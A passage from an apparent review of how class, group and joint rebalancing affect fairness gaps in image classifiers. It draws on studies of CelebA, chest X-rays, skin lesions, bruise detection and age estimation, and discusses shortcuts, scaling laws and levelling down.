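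The entangled case fails for a different reason. The noise is red only when the digit is small and the image belongs to the first group, and blue otherwise. After joint balancing, a quarter of the images have red noise, and all of those show small digits. The test set also contains large digits with red noise. The network had never seen that combination and had learned that red noise always comes with a small digit, which explains the worst-group accuracy of exactly zero. No set of weights could have prevented this, because the training data contain no large digits with red noise to weight.

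Schrouff and colleagues consider a version in which the classifier's only input is colour. In jointly balanced data, the probability that an image shows a large digit is 2/3 if it is blue and 0 if it is red. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every blue image as large. It correctly identifies all the large digits in both groups, so the TPR gap is zero. But the small digits are all red in the first group and all blue in the second, so the FPR is 0% in the first and 100% in the second, the largest possible gap, even though class and group are perfectly jointly balanced.

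Of the four experiments, only the review experiment directly compares joint balancing with class balancing. Joint balancing did much better on WGA and on the gap, although both classifiers were only slightly better than guessing overall. It also had a drawback that is absent in the simple digit case. A review can be rated helpful because it is well written or because of the hidden factor that also influences the group, so among helpful reviews, the group that the hidden factor favours will contain more badly written ones. Joint balancing keeps the reviews within each cell as they are, so it creates a link between writing quality and group that the original data did not have. Accuracy on the data used for training was 65.8% with class balancing and 57.4% with joint balancing.

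With real photographs the causal graph is unknown, and Schrouff and colleagues had to infer it from the results. They trained on a jointly balanced sample of 4,096 CelebA faces and tested on 400:

| Training | Accuracy | WGA | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Joint balancing | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Joint balancing, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
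| Penalty on group differences, no balancing | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Joint balancing halved the gap. Starting from a better network hardly reduced it further, so poor features were probably not the main cause of the remaining gap. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another confounder, like the cross in the digits, but they found no single attribute in the balanced data that would explain it.

The last row looks like a case of levelling down. The penalty pushed the groups' scores within each class together until the gap was almost zero, but WGA fell to less than half its level under ordinary training. Most likely, the network correctly classified few blond people of either sex, which lowers overall accuracy only slightly when most people are not blond. The same penalty markedly improved WGA on the entangled digits. With the second shortcut, it reduced WGA to chance level, probably because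 the network then relied on the cross alone.

### A suspected cause in real X-rays

Sex gaps in detecting pneumothorax (air in the chest that collapses a lung) are a real case with the same structure as the planted pacemakers. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CheXpert and on another large public collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. Their training sets contained no women, half women or only women. On the NIH images, the AUROC for pneumothorax was higher for men with all three training sets, including the one with only women, whereas on CheXpert it was higher for women.

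This reversal is hard to reconcile with a biological cause, which should favour the same sex in both collections. Breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs, had been one candidate. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image to remove it, and the gap remained. They also tested each network on the other collection. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. Something in the test images evidently mattered more than who was in the training set, but Weng and colleagues could not identify it.

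Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *Slicing Through Bias*. They sorted the X-rays into clusters using the network's own features and compared the clusters it classified well with those it classified badly. The clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube used to treat pneumothorax. Networks can use the drain as a shortcut because most people who have one have, or recently had, the disease. Consistent with this, X-rays with a drain received higher scores than those without one in both collections, for men and women and for patients with and without pneumothorax.

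The drains are not equally common in the two sexes:

| | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Consider a crude classifier that detects only drains and diagnoses pneumothorax whenever it finds one. On CheXpert it would have almost the same TPR for both sexes, but its FPR would be 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women. The AUROC of a single yes-or-no clue is

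½ + (TPR − FPR) / 2

which gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. On the NIH images, the drain would instead reveal more of the sick men than of the sick women. The shortcut would thus favour women in CheXpert and probably men in the NIH collection, which is the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. (The NIH collection has no drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, so its AUROC can't be worked out in this way.)

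Olesen and colleagues trained on data that already contained equal numbers of men and women. Each percentage in the table describes one sex within one class, so balancing by sex, by disease or by both does not change it, as with the pacemakers. Only weights that depend on the drain could remove the association between drain and disease.

Olesen and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing AUROC for men and women on CheXpert twice, first with drains at their natural prevalence and then with drains equally common in both sexes. The difference was significant in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drains account for a large part of the gap.

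This is good evidence, but weaker than a planted shortcut can provide. A difference that is no longer significant has not necessarily disappeared, and only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, some of them from people without medical training. The ten training runs behind the comparison also drew on the same collection of patients, so the p-values are of little use in judging whether the result would hold for new ones. Olesen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that patients in the well and badly classified clusters also differed in their other diseases.

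The most important limitation is that they rebalanced only the test images and retrained no network. The comparison shows that the gap depends on who has a drain, but it doesn't show that training on drain-balanced data would close it. A network that stopped using drains might become better at recognising an untreated pneumothorax, the case in which a diagnosis is most useful. Or it might only lose accuracy on patients with drains, which would close the gap by levelling down.

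Removing one shortcut may also expose another. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Olesen and colleagues found that the clusters differed in how often ECG cables were visible. They labelled 100 X-rays from each cluster themselves, because neither collection records the presence of cables. Among patients without the disease, cables were visible in 95% of the labelled X-rays from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%.

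## Experiments that vary a group's share of the training data

A shortcut can harm a group that already supplies half of the training images. Other gaps may arise simply because the training data includes too few people from the worse-off group. To test this, researchers vary each group's share of the training images while keeping the total number fixed. If a group needs more data, its accuracy should rise with its share. Class balancing changes these shares as a side effect, so the experiments also indicate how much that change matters.

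### Leaving out one sex

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. Men and women contributed the same number of images of each disease, so changing the share of women did not change how common each disease was or how it was associated with sex.

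Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The same pattern appeared in CheXpert and with two other kinds of network. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the average AUROC for that sex over the 14 diseases was significantly lower than with an equal mix. But an equal mix worked about as well for each sex as training only on that sex.

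Up to a point, images of men and women could replace each other. Cutting the share of women from 100% to 50% halved the number of images of women, but the images of men that replaced them made up for the loss. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% halved the number again, and this time the added images of men did not make up for it. Compared with training on one sex, training on an equal mix raised AUROC for the sex that had been left out without measurably lowering it for the other, so it narrowed the gap, at least as measured by AUROC.

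The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the 20 splits come from one collection and share many images. The experiment also doesn't show that the training mix explains why classifiers perform better on one sex than the other. Weng and colleagues found that, in the same collection, classifiers trained only on women still had a higher AUROC for men on pneumothorax.

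### A scaling law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the diminishing returns with a formula for the error in group g:

error(g) ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training images from the group and n is the total number. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own images reduce. The second term falls with every added image, regardless of group. The last term, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some labels are wrong. The exponents p_g and q_g determine how fast the first two terms fall. If a developer trained a separate network for each group, τ_g would be zero, because no network would learn from another group's images. If the group made no difference to the task, σ_g would be zero and the group's share of the training data would not affect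 its error.

Suppose that p is the same for all groups and the developer wants the lowest average error in a population where group g has the share γ_g. At the best mix, exchanging one image of group A for one of group B must leave the average error unchanged. This requires γ_g σ_g² n_g^(−p−1) to be equal across groups, so the best share of the training data is proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

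With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 19% of the images if both groups have the same σ², and 37% if its σ² is four times the other group's. In both examples, the best share is between the group's share of the population and an equal split.

Equal errors are a different goal and need a different mix. Take two groups of equal size in the population, with σ² twice as large in group A and everything else the same. The average error is lowest when group A supplies 61% of the images. The errors are equal only when it supplies 80%, since

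n_A / n_B = (σ_A² / σ_B²)^(1/p) = 2² = 4

Raising group A's share of the training data from 61% to 80% closes the remaining gap, but mostly by levelling down. Two thirds of the reduction comes from higher error in group B, and one third from lower error in group A.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, two of which contained images. In one, a network classified pictures of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves by air or by land. The second term was practically zero for both groups, so pictures of vehicles did not help with animals. Doubling a group's own images reduced its error by about 30%. The other image dataset, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), was used to recognise malignant skin lesions in patients under 55 and in those aged 55 or over. Images of younger patients hardly improved results for older patients, while the younger group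 benefited from a larger total number of images. Doubling the images of older patients reduced their error, measured as 1 − AUROC, by only 13%.

The fitted values are too unstable to show exactly what data a developer should collect. In an experiment with book reviews, Rolf and colleagues estimated the formula from a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews and used it to choose the mix of genres in a new sample of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

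### Extra weight and extra images

Class balancing usually works with the images a developer already has, whereas these sweeps replace images of one group with new images of another. Rolf and colleagues compared the two approaches on their image datasets by training networks at each mix with and without importance sampling, which draws images of an under-represented group more often until its weight matches its share of the population. Importance sampling helped most when one group was nearly absent and made little difference once the mix was good. It helped less than starting from a better mix.

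The reason is partly statistical. If a group supplies 1% of the images and the developer raises its weight to 50%, the training loss has the same expected value as if the group had supplied half of the images. But half of the weight is now on 1% of the images, so the variance of the random error from this group is 50 times as large.

More training images can also hurt performance. The full skin dataset has 16,965 training images, of which 7,401 come from a single study, SONIC, and show only benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left out SONIC, the AUROC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. They suggest that differences in the shares of malignant lesions may be part of the reason. Leaving out SONIC resembles class subsetting, because it removes thousands of images from the common class. But the gain can't be credited to the class ratio alone, because random subsetting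 would have removed images from every study, while this removed one source entirely, along with any reason for the network to treat that source's appearance as a sign of a benign lesion.

### When equal shares leave one group behind

In Rolf's formula, a group needs more than half of the images when its term is larger. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, tested this by making a task harder for one group. They generated artificial data for men and women, flipped a share of the women's labels at random, and varied the proportion of women in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the classes balanced. Without flipped labels, an equal mix of men and women gave the smallest accuracy gap. The more labels they flipped, the more women the best mix contained. This agrees with Borza and colleagues' calculation that a group with noisier labels needs more examples.

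They then trained networks on real images from CelebA, taking the same number of faces in all four cells. The networks were still less accurate on men when the mix was equal. The gap was smallest when men supplied 80% of the training images. It was 3.4 points smaller than with equal shares, and overall accuracy was 0.45 points higher. If half of the test images showed men, these figures imply that accuracy rose by about 2.2 points for men and fell by about 1.2 for women. More than a third of the reduction in the gap would then come from lower accuracy on women, even though overall accuracy rose.

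On chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect lung opacity, the gap between the sexes was smallest with 60% women in the training data. This result is weaker because the sexes hardly differed with an equal mix, so the smallest gap may have been a chance fluctuation. Claucich and colleagues also define the harder group as the one that does worse with equal shares, though they acknowledge that a group can do worse for another reason, such as having more varied images.

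Unlike changing the proportions of men and women in the training data, averaging the predictions of 20 networks did not lower accuracy for either sex. On CelebA with 80% men, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women compared with a single network.

The theoretical paper *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) examines whether an equal mix of four cells is the only mix that gives the best result for the worst-served cell. It analyses a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line, described by one number for the line's direction and one for its position. Since four shares that add up to one can vary in three independent ways, and the classifier in only two, different mixes can produce the same classifier. This is one reason to doubt that the equal mix is uniquely best.

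### Groups whose share hardly matters

Training on more images of a group doesn't always improve a model's performance on that group. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained networks to outline organs in CT scans. In one dataset, networks trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys better than networks trained only on women. They suggest that a varied set of patients doesn't necessarily provide a varied set of images. Outlining organs differs from classifying images, but the same could happen in a classifier if one group's images are more varied or of better quality.

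In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated why accuracy depends on a group's share of the training data for some groups and not others. They used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, skin lesion images from HAM10000, and online comments. For each attribute, they made 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They ran each mix nine times, using three networks and three random splits. They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and averaged the two groups' slopes. A slope of 0.05 means that a group's balanced accuracy rises by 5 points when its share goes from 0% to 100%.

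The slopes ranged from 0 to about 0.14. These are some of the results for images:

| Attribute | Slope, all layers retrained | Slope, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays: race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Chest X-rays: age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays: frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
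| Skin lesions: sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions: age | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| Skin lesions: source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions: random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The random split is a useful control because its true slope is zero. Its estimated slope of −0.010 suggests that slopes of this size in the skin data may be noise. In the chest X-rays, scanner type and view mattered several times as much as sex or race.

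Alloula and colleagues trained their networks differently from Larrazabal and colleagues, which may explain why the tiny slope for sex seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues' results. Alloula and colleagues first trained each network on 33,237 X-rays with the natural mix of patients and varied the mix only in a second round, so even a network whose second round contained no women had already learned from thousands of them. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays. When Alloula and colleagues skipped the first round and trained from scratch, the slopes of the loss were about ten times as steep as when they retrained the last layer. A group's share therefore matters much less once a network has learned the task from a mixed population.

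### Three explanations that did not hold up

Alloula and colleagues tested three ideas about which groups are most sensitive to their share of the training data. Developers often assume that more data will help groups that were rare in earlier training, or groups on which the network does badly. The third idea is that groups with imbalanced classes would be more sensitive, because changing a group's share also changes the class ratio. The researchers correlated each property with the slope of a group's loss against its share, where a negative slope means that the group benefits from a larger share.

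| Property of the group | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the earlier training data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy before retraining | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

A group's earlier share of the training data did not significantly predict sensitivity in any dataset, and neither initial accuracy nor class imbalance predicted it in every dataset. Lower initial accuracy correlated significantly with a larger benefit in the X-rays and the comments. Class imbalance had a very strong correlation with sensitivity in the comments but a negligible one in the images. The skin data include only ten groups, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. A developer can't rely on these three predictors, but the evidence doesn't show that they always fail.

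### Latent separation

The explanation that Alloula and colleagues propose concerns the features that a network computes before its last layer. If the features of healthy men and healthy women look alike, and so do those of ill men and ill women, images of men teach the last layer what it needs to know about women. If the features differ, the network needs examples of both. They call the difference latent separation and measure it by total variation distance, separately for each class:

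TV = the maximum over all regions S of |P(Z in S | Y = y, A = 1) − P(Z in S | Y = y, A = 0)|

Z stands for the features, Y for the class and A for the group. A distance of 0 means the two groups have identical features within a class, and a distance of 1 means they don't overlap.

Their theorem compares two last layers trained on different mixes but on the same features. If TV is at most ε in both classes, then for either group

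change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where accuracy means balanced accuracy and both changes are absolute. The proof takes only a few steps. A last layer divides the space of features into a positive and a negative region, so a group's TPR is the share of its positives whose features fall in the positive region. By the definition of TV, that share can differ from the TPR of all positives by at most ε. The same holds for negatives. Each group's accuracy therefore stays within ε of overall accuracy under the first last layer and under the second, which gives the 2ε.

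The definition also implies that if no region separates the groups by more than ε within a class, the TPR gap and the FPR gap are both at most ε, for every last layer and every threshold. Class balancing that retrains only the last layer, or only moves the threshold, then can't produce a gap larger than ε in either rate. When TV is large, the theorem doesn't guarantee whether the groups will respond to their shares or whether a gap will change.

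The bound is hard to apply to a real network. The theorem concerns all the features together (1,024 in the X-ray network), but Alloula and colleagues measured the distance for each feature separately and averaged the results. Two groups can look similar on every feature and still differ clearly in combination, so a low average doesn't establish a low ε. Small samples, on the other hand, inflate the estimates. In the skin data, even random groups had a distance above 0.25, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

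The measure was a rough predictor, but it worked better than the three older explanations. In the digit dataset, where the researchers controlled the classes and colours, separation between low and high digits was about twice that between red and green ones. Accuracy depended on the share of low and high digits but hardly on the share of each colour. Separation also correlated with sensitivity in the other datasets, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained all layers or trained from scratch. The lowest of these is weak evidence because each dataset has at most 11 attributes.

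Alloula and colleagues also used the measure to predict which attributes would matter for balancing in two large radiology models trained on over a million images each. Balancing by view or scanner raised average accuracy in the affected groups by about 3 points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect, as predicted.

To test whether separation is a cause, they added a penalty to the first round of training that pushed the groups' features together. This reduced the measured distance by 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the network may have become insensitive to the mix because it lost information it needed, rather than because it learned something that applies to everyone.

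### When every person is a class

In one sweep, class-balanced sampling itself did harm. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) studied networks that identify the person in a photograph from among many known people. During training, each person is a separate class, so class-balanced sampling draws every person equally often, regardless of how many photographs of them there are. After training, the network compares a new photograph with a gallery and picks the closest match. Accuracy is the share of photographs for which that match shows the right person.

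In the first of two experiments with 70,000 CelebA training photographs, researchers varied the number of men and women and kept the number of photographs per person constant. Accuracy for each sex rose as its share grew, with the steepest drop when that sex was absent from the training data. With equal shares, accuracy was higher for men, and the gap closed when only about 10% of the people were men. In one of the smaller networks, it closed because men's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.1%, while women's barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.9%.

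In the second, they kept 3,967 men and 3,967 women and varied the number of photographs per person. These are the results for one of the larger networks, ResNet-152 with a loss called CosFace:

| Men's share of the photographs | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| 60% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
| 70% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
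| 80% | 92.8% | 75.3% |

Accuracy on women peaks when they make up 60% of the training photographs and then falls, even though the network trains on more photographs of women. Accuracy on men also falls when their share is high. Cherepanova and colleagues traced this to class-balanced sampling, because networks trained without it performed better with unequal numbers of photographs per person.

The sampling method may explain this result. There are as many men as women, so each sex supplies half of the draws whatever its share of the photographs. When 80% of the photographs show women, the extra photographs add variety but don't increase women's share of the draws. Each photograph of a man is drawn four times as often as each photograph of a woman, and each man has only three or four photographs. The network may memorise these few photographs and learn poorer features for everybody. This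 would resemble the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw with class upsampling, but Cherepanova and colleagues did not test for memorisation.

The two sweeps can also be compared where both use 14,000 photographs of women and 56,000 of men. In this network, women's accuracy is 88.6% when those 14,000 photographs show 793 women, with about 18 photographs each, and 75.3% when they show 3,967 women, with three or four each. Class-balanced sampling gives women a fifth of the draws in the first case and half in the second. Women's accuracy is 13 points lower in the second case despite their larger share of the draws, although the number of photographs per person also differs.

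Accuracy for men and women was closest when about 20% of the training photographs showed men. All six networks tested were less accurate for both sexes with this mix than with an equal one. In the table, accuracy falls by 8 points for men and 2 for women, so the gap goes from 4.7 points in men's favor to 1.3 in women's.

Some of the gap doesn't come from the training mix, since untrained networks with random weights also identified men more accurately than women. The gap also depends on the test set, because having more women in the gallery creates more possible false matches for each woman. With 90% men in training, the larger network had a gap of 7.9 points on a gallery with equal numbers of men and women, but only 2.3 points on a smaller gallery with 90% men. A developer who randomly splits an unequal collection into training and test images could therefore miss most of the gap. *Effect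 of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) avoids this by using one evenly mixed test set for networks trained on mostly young, evenly mixed and mostly old patients. According to the paper, this isolates the effect of training but doesn't predict accuracy in the real population.

### From a group's share to class balancing

The slopes give a rough estimate of how much class balancing affects accuracy by changing each group's share of the data. In CelebA, class balancing lowers men's share by 14.9 points. With the steepest slope in Alloula and colleagues' table, 0.129, this would lower men's balanced accuracy by about 2 points. With the slope for sex in chest X-rays, it would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. In Seo and Han's experiments, class upweighting raised the TPR of blond men by 36 points. The slopes come from other tasks and are about twice as steep when a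 group's share is near 0% or 100%, but the difference is large enough to suggest that class balancing changes errors mainly through the class ratio and much less through the number of men and women.

This estimate treats a group as a single block, as the sweeps do when they add men of both classes together. Class balancing instead gives blond men more weight and non-blond men less. If the classes need separate evidence, as they probably do for hair colour, the network then learns more about blond men and less about non-blond men. None of these experiments varied the share of a single cell, such as blond men, while keeping the rest in proportion.

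Some sweeps also unintentionally change the class ratio. Larrazabal, Claucich and their colleagues prevented this by matching the classes. In the skin data of Alloula and colleagues, 8% of the lesions are malignant in patients under 50 and 27% in older ones. Replacing all the younger patients with older ones therefore raises the log-odds of "malignant" by 1.45 from the class ratio alone, nearly as much as the 1.74 that class balancing adds in CelebA. Such a shift tends to make balanced accuracy rise with a group's share for one group and fall for the other, so averaging the two slopes can hide the effect. With only the last layer retrained, the slope for age was negative for balanced accuracy (−0.011) but slightly positive for AUROC (0.004), as one would expect if the mix had moved the operating point without making the ranking worse.

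A gap could also have moved from one error type to the other without showing in the published results. Larrazabal and colleagues report AUROC, Claucich and colleagues accuracy, and Alloula and colleagues mainly loss, balanced accuracy and AUROC. These metrics all combine the two types of error. If a group's TPR and FPR both rise by 10 points, its balanced accuracy is unchanged and its slope is zero.

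## Audits that compare each group's errors before and after rebalancing

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) reports true and false positive rates for pneumonia detection in women and in men, before and after an intervention, measured on the same people. The sweeps leave out this comparison.

The researchers used 26,684 chest X-rays from a public competition, a curated subset of the NIH collection. They set aside 1,000 for testing, with 250 each from women with pneumonia, women without it, men with it, and men without it. They trained a network five times with different random seeds and averaged the five scores for each patient. Then they trained five more networks with two changes. First, every training batch contained equal numbers of images from the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. This is joint balancing, although the paper calls it group-balanced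 sampling. Second, they used adversarial debiasing, which adds a branch trained to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features, while training also alters those features to make the prediction harder.

| Out of 250 X-rays each | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: pneumonia found | 200 | 201 | +1 |
| Men: pneumonia found | 205 | 215 | +10 |
| Women: false alarms | 73 | 69 | −4 |
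| Men: false alarms | 55 | 63 | +8 |

After rebalancing, the gap between women and men in specificity (or FPR) fell from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but the gap in sensitivity (or TPR) rose from 2.0 to 5.6. In this gap shift, women went from having many more false alarms than men to having more missed cases. The sum of the two gaps fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points.

The gap in false alarms between women and men also narrowed mostly because results for men got worse. It fell by 12, from 18 to 6, because women had 4 fewer false alarms and men had 8 more. Someone who saw only the specificity gap would probably conclude that the intervention had mainly helped women.

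The AUROCs suggest a more favourable interpretation. Women's AUROC rose from 0.837 to 0.851, so the new networks may rank their X-rays slightly better. Men's detections and false alarms both increased while their AUROC hardly changed, from 0.882 to 0.878, which is what a lower threshold would produce. Haupt and colleagues did use a lower threshold for the new networks, 0.425 instead of 0.462, choosing each on validation images to maximise TPR minus FPR. The new networks labelled 548 of the 1,000 X-rays as pneumonia, up from 533. Raising their threshold until they also labelled 533 would show how much of the shift is due to the threshold.

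All of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty. After the intervention, the 95% interval was −0.054 to 0.099 for the specificity gap and −0.006 to 0.122 for the sensitivity gap. Both include zero, so the sexes may not differ, but the specificity gap may also be as large as it was before the intervention, when its interval narrowly excluded zero (0.006 to 0.145). Judging whether a gap changed requires an interval for the change itself, which Haupt and colleagues do not report for the sex gaps.

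The balance between missed cases and false alarms also depends on how common pneumonia is. Half of the test patients had it. If only 10% had it in a group of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same error rates would mean about 14 fewer false alarms for women and 29 more for men, with four more cases found in men and less than one more in women. Haupt and colleagues therefore don't call the new networks fairer in general. A hospital that screens for pneumonia may care most about missed cases, while one where an alarm leads straight to antibiotics or admission may care more about false alarms.

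### How much the balancing contributed

Haupt and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Joint balancing alone reduced the AUROC gap from 0.045 to 0.027, adversarial debiasing alone reduced it to 0.003, and the two together reduced it to 0.026. The gap was larger with both than with adversarial debiasing alone, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. The interval for balancing alone ran from −0.018 to 0.073. An AUROC gap also can't show whether balancing alone moved the disparity from false alarms to missed cases.

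Haupt and colleagues suggest that the original gap may partly reflect the training data, in which 57% of the patients were men. But that imbalance is mild compared with the three-to-one mix at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear loss of performance.

The network may also have relied on something outside the lungs. Haupt and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the ordinary network. On average, 64.7% of the highlighted activity was inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, but in women's false alarms it was 42.0%. These heat maps are coarse and often spill over into neighbouring regions, so this is weak evidence. But if breast tissue or the edge of the image contributes to women's false alarms, equal cell sizes won't remove that cause.

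The experiment says little about class balancing as such, because equal cells balance the classes and the sexes at once. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, did oversample the rarer class alone. Their four tasks were to detect COVID-19 and other abnormalities in chest X-rays, and glaucoma and late macular degeneration in photographs of the eye. For each group a they measured

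P(R₁ > R₀), with the positive drawn from group a and the negative from the whole dataset

and took the difference between the best and the worst group. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so if oversampling reduces the difference, it must have changed the ranking. Lin and colleagues report that it did improve fairness "in certain instances", but less than their own method, which penalises wrongly ranked pairs of images. This is weak evidence that class balancing sometimes does more than move the threshold. In the COVID-19 data it could hardly have done anything, since 50.6% of the images were already positive, compared with 6.2% in the glaucoma data. The measure also leaves out how each group's own negatives rank, so an increase in one group's false alarms might not appear in it.

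### Bruises and skin tone

Aminfar, Scafide and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Bruise Detection*, report a similar exchange of errors for skin tone. Their network doesn't classify whole images but draws boxes around bruises, in photographs taken under white light or under violet and blue light that makes bruises stand out. They trained it on the original collection, where light skin is over-represented, and on a version with equal numbers of images for each of six skin tones. This is group balancing. The table gives the percentage of test images in which the network missed the bruise, and the percentage in which it drew too many boxes:

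| Skin tone | Missed, before | Missed, after | Too many boxes, before | Too many boxes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 8.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Light | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Intermediate | 8.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Tan | 15.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Brown | 12.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Dark | 14.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 11.9 |

The miss rate fell significantly for intermediate, brown and dark skin. Across all six tones, the result is a gap shift, since the difference between the best and worst tone fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points for misses but rose from 3.8 to 12.4 points for surplus boxes. For dark and light skin alone, it looks more like a gap reduction, because the difference in misses disappeared and surplus boxes increased by about 9 points for both.

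A lower threshold would also produce fewer misses and more surplus boxes, as in the theoretical example with two groups. The threshold stayed at 0.5, but the network's confidence scores tended to rise after balancing, which has the same effect. However, Aminfar and colleagues found that most of the surplus boxes were duplicates around a real bruise. These duplicates are less serious than false alarms on healthy skin, and merging overlapping boxes could remove many of them.

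A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the networks before and after balancing faced different test sets, because Aminfar and colleagues balanced the collection before dividing it into training and test images. When they balanced by lighting and camera filter instead of skin tone, the miss rate for brown skin also fell, from 12.3% to 4.6%, although it hardly changed for dark skin (14.9% to 13.6%). Part of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the balance of skin tones. Every injury in the main test set also appeared in other photographs in the training set. In a separate comparison, the network's average precision was 0.82 on injuries seen in training and 0.70 on new ones.

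### When the gap closes because results get worse

In 2022, Zietlow and colleagues tested many of the fairness methods then in use for image classification and found that they generally reduced gaps by making the classifier worse for all groups, and most of all for the best-served ones. Only their own method, which creates additional training images for groups with poor results, improved accuracy for those groups. A year later, Zong, Yang and Hospedales published MEDFAIR, a benchmark of eleven training methods for medical images, including resampling. None of the methods designed to reduce bias was significantly fairer than ordinary training. The rule for choosing the final network mattered more, which agrees with the CelebA results of Youbi Idrissi, Yang and their colleagues.

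A more recent example concerns networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Panić (2025), in *The Impact of Demographic Composition in UTKFace and APPA-REAL Datasets on Fairness*, reanalyses experiments by Panić, Marjanović and Bezdan, in *Ethnic Representation Matters*. The network predicts a number instead of a class, so the errors are in years and there are no false positives or negatives. The researchers compared the original face datasets with versions in which they oversampled the smaller ethnic groups to parity, and with more than 30 further versions per dataset in which they removed part of one group from the balanced data. These are some of the average errors:

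| Dataset and version | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA-REAL, original | 6.42 | 6.45 | 6.86 |
| APPA-REAL, oversampled to parity | 6.45 | 6.97 | 6.57 |
| APPA-REAL, smallest differences | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.07 |

Oversampling to parity moved the disparity from one group to another. The Asian group's error fell by 0.29 years, the Black group's rose by 0.52, and the standard deviation of the three groups' errors rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. The dataset has 6,686 white, 674 Asian and 231 Black faces, so parity means using each Asian face about 10 times and each Black face about 29 times. Panić suspects that the network overfitted the few Black faces, which would resemble the collapse of upsampled networks on CelebA.

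Removing a fifth of the white faces from the balanced data produced the smallest differences between groups. The standard deviation fell to 0.04, but every group's error was higher than in the original, by 0.75 years for white people, 0.72 for Black people and 0.21 for Asian people.

In UTKFace, the other dataset, the Asian group is the smallest, at 15.6% of the images, but has the lowest error, at 3.67 years. The error is 5.38 years for the white group and 5.04 for the Black group, in which the researchers included people labelled Indian. Oversampling to parity increased the standard deviation of the three groups' errors from 0.74 to 0.86. Removing 90% of the Asian faces from the balanced data produced the smallest standard deviation, 0.30, but raised the Asian group's error to about 5.00 years and the white group's to 5.73. The gap between these two groups narrowed by 0.98 years because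 the Asian group's error rose by 1.33 years and the white group's by 0.35.

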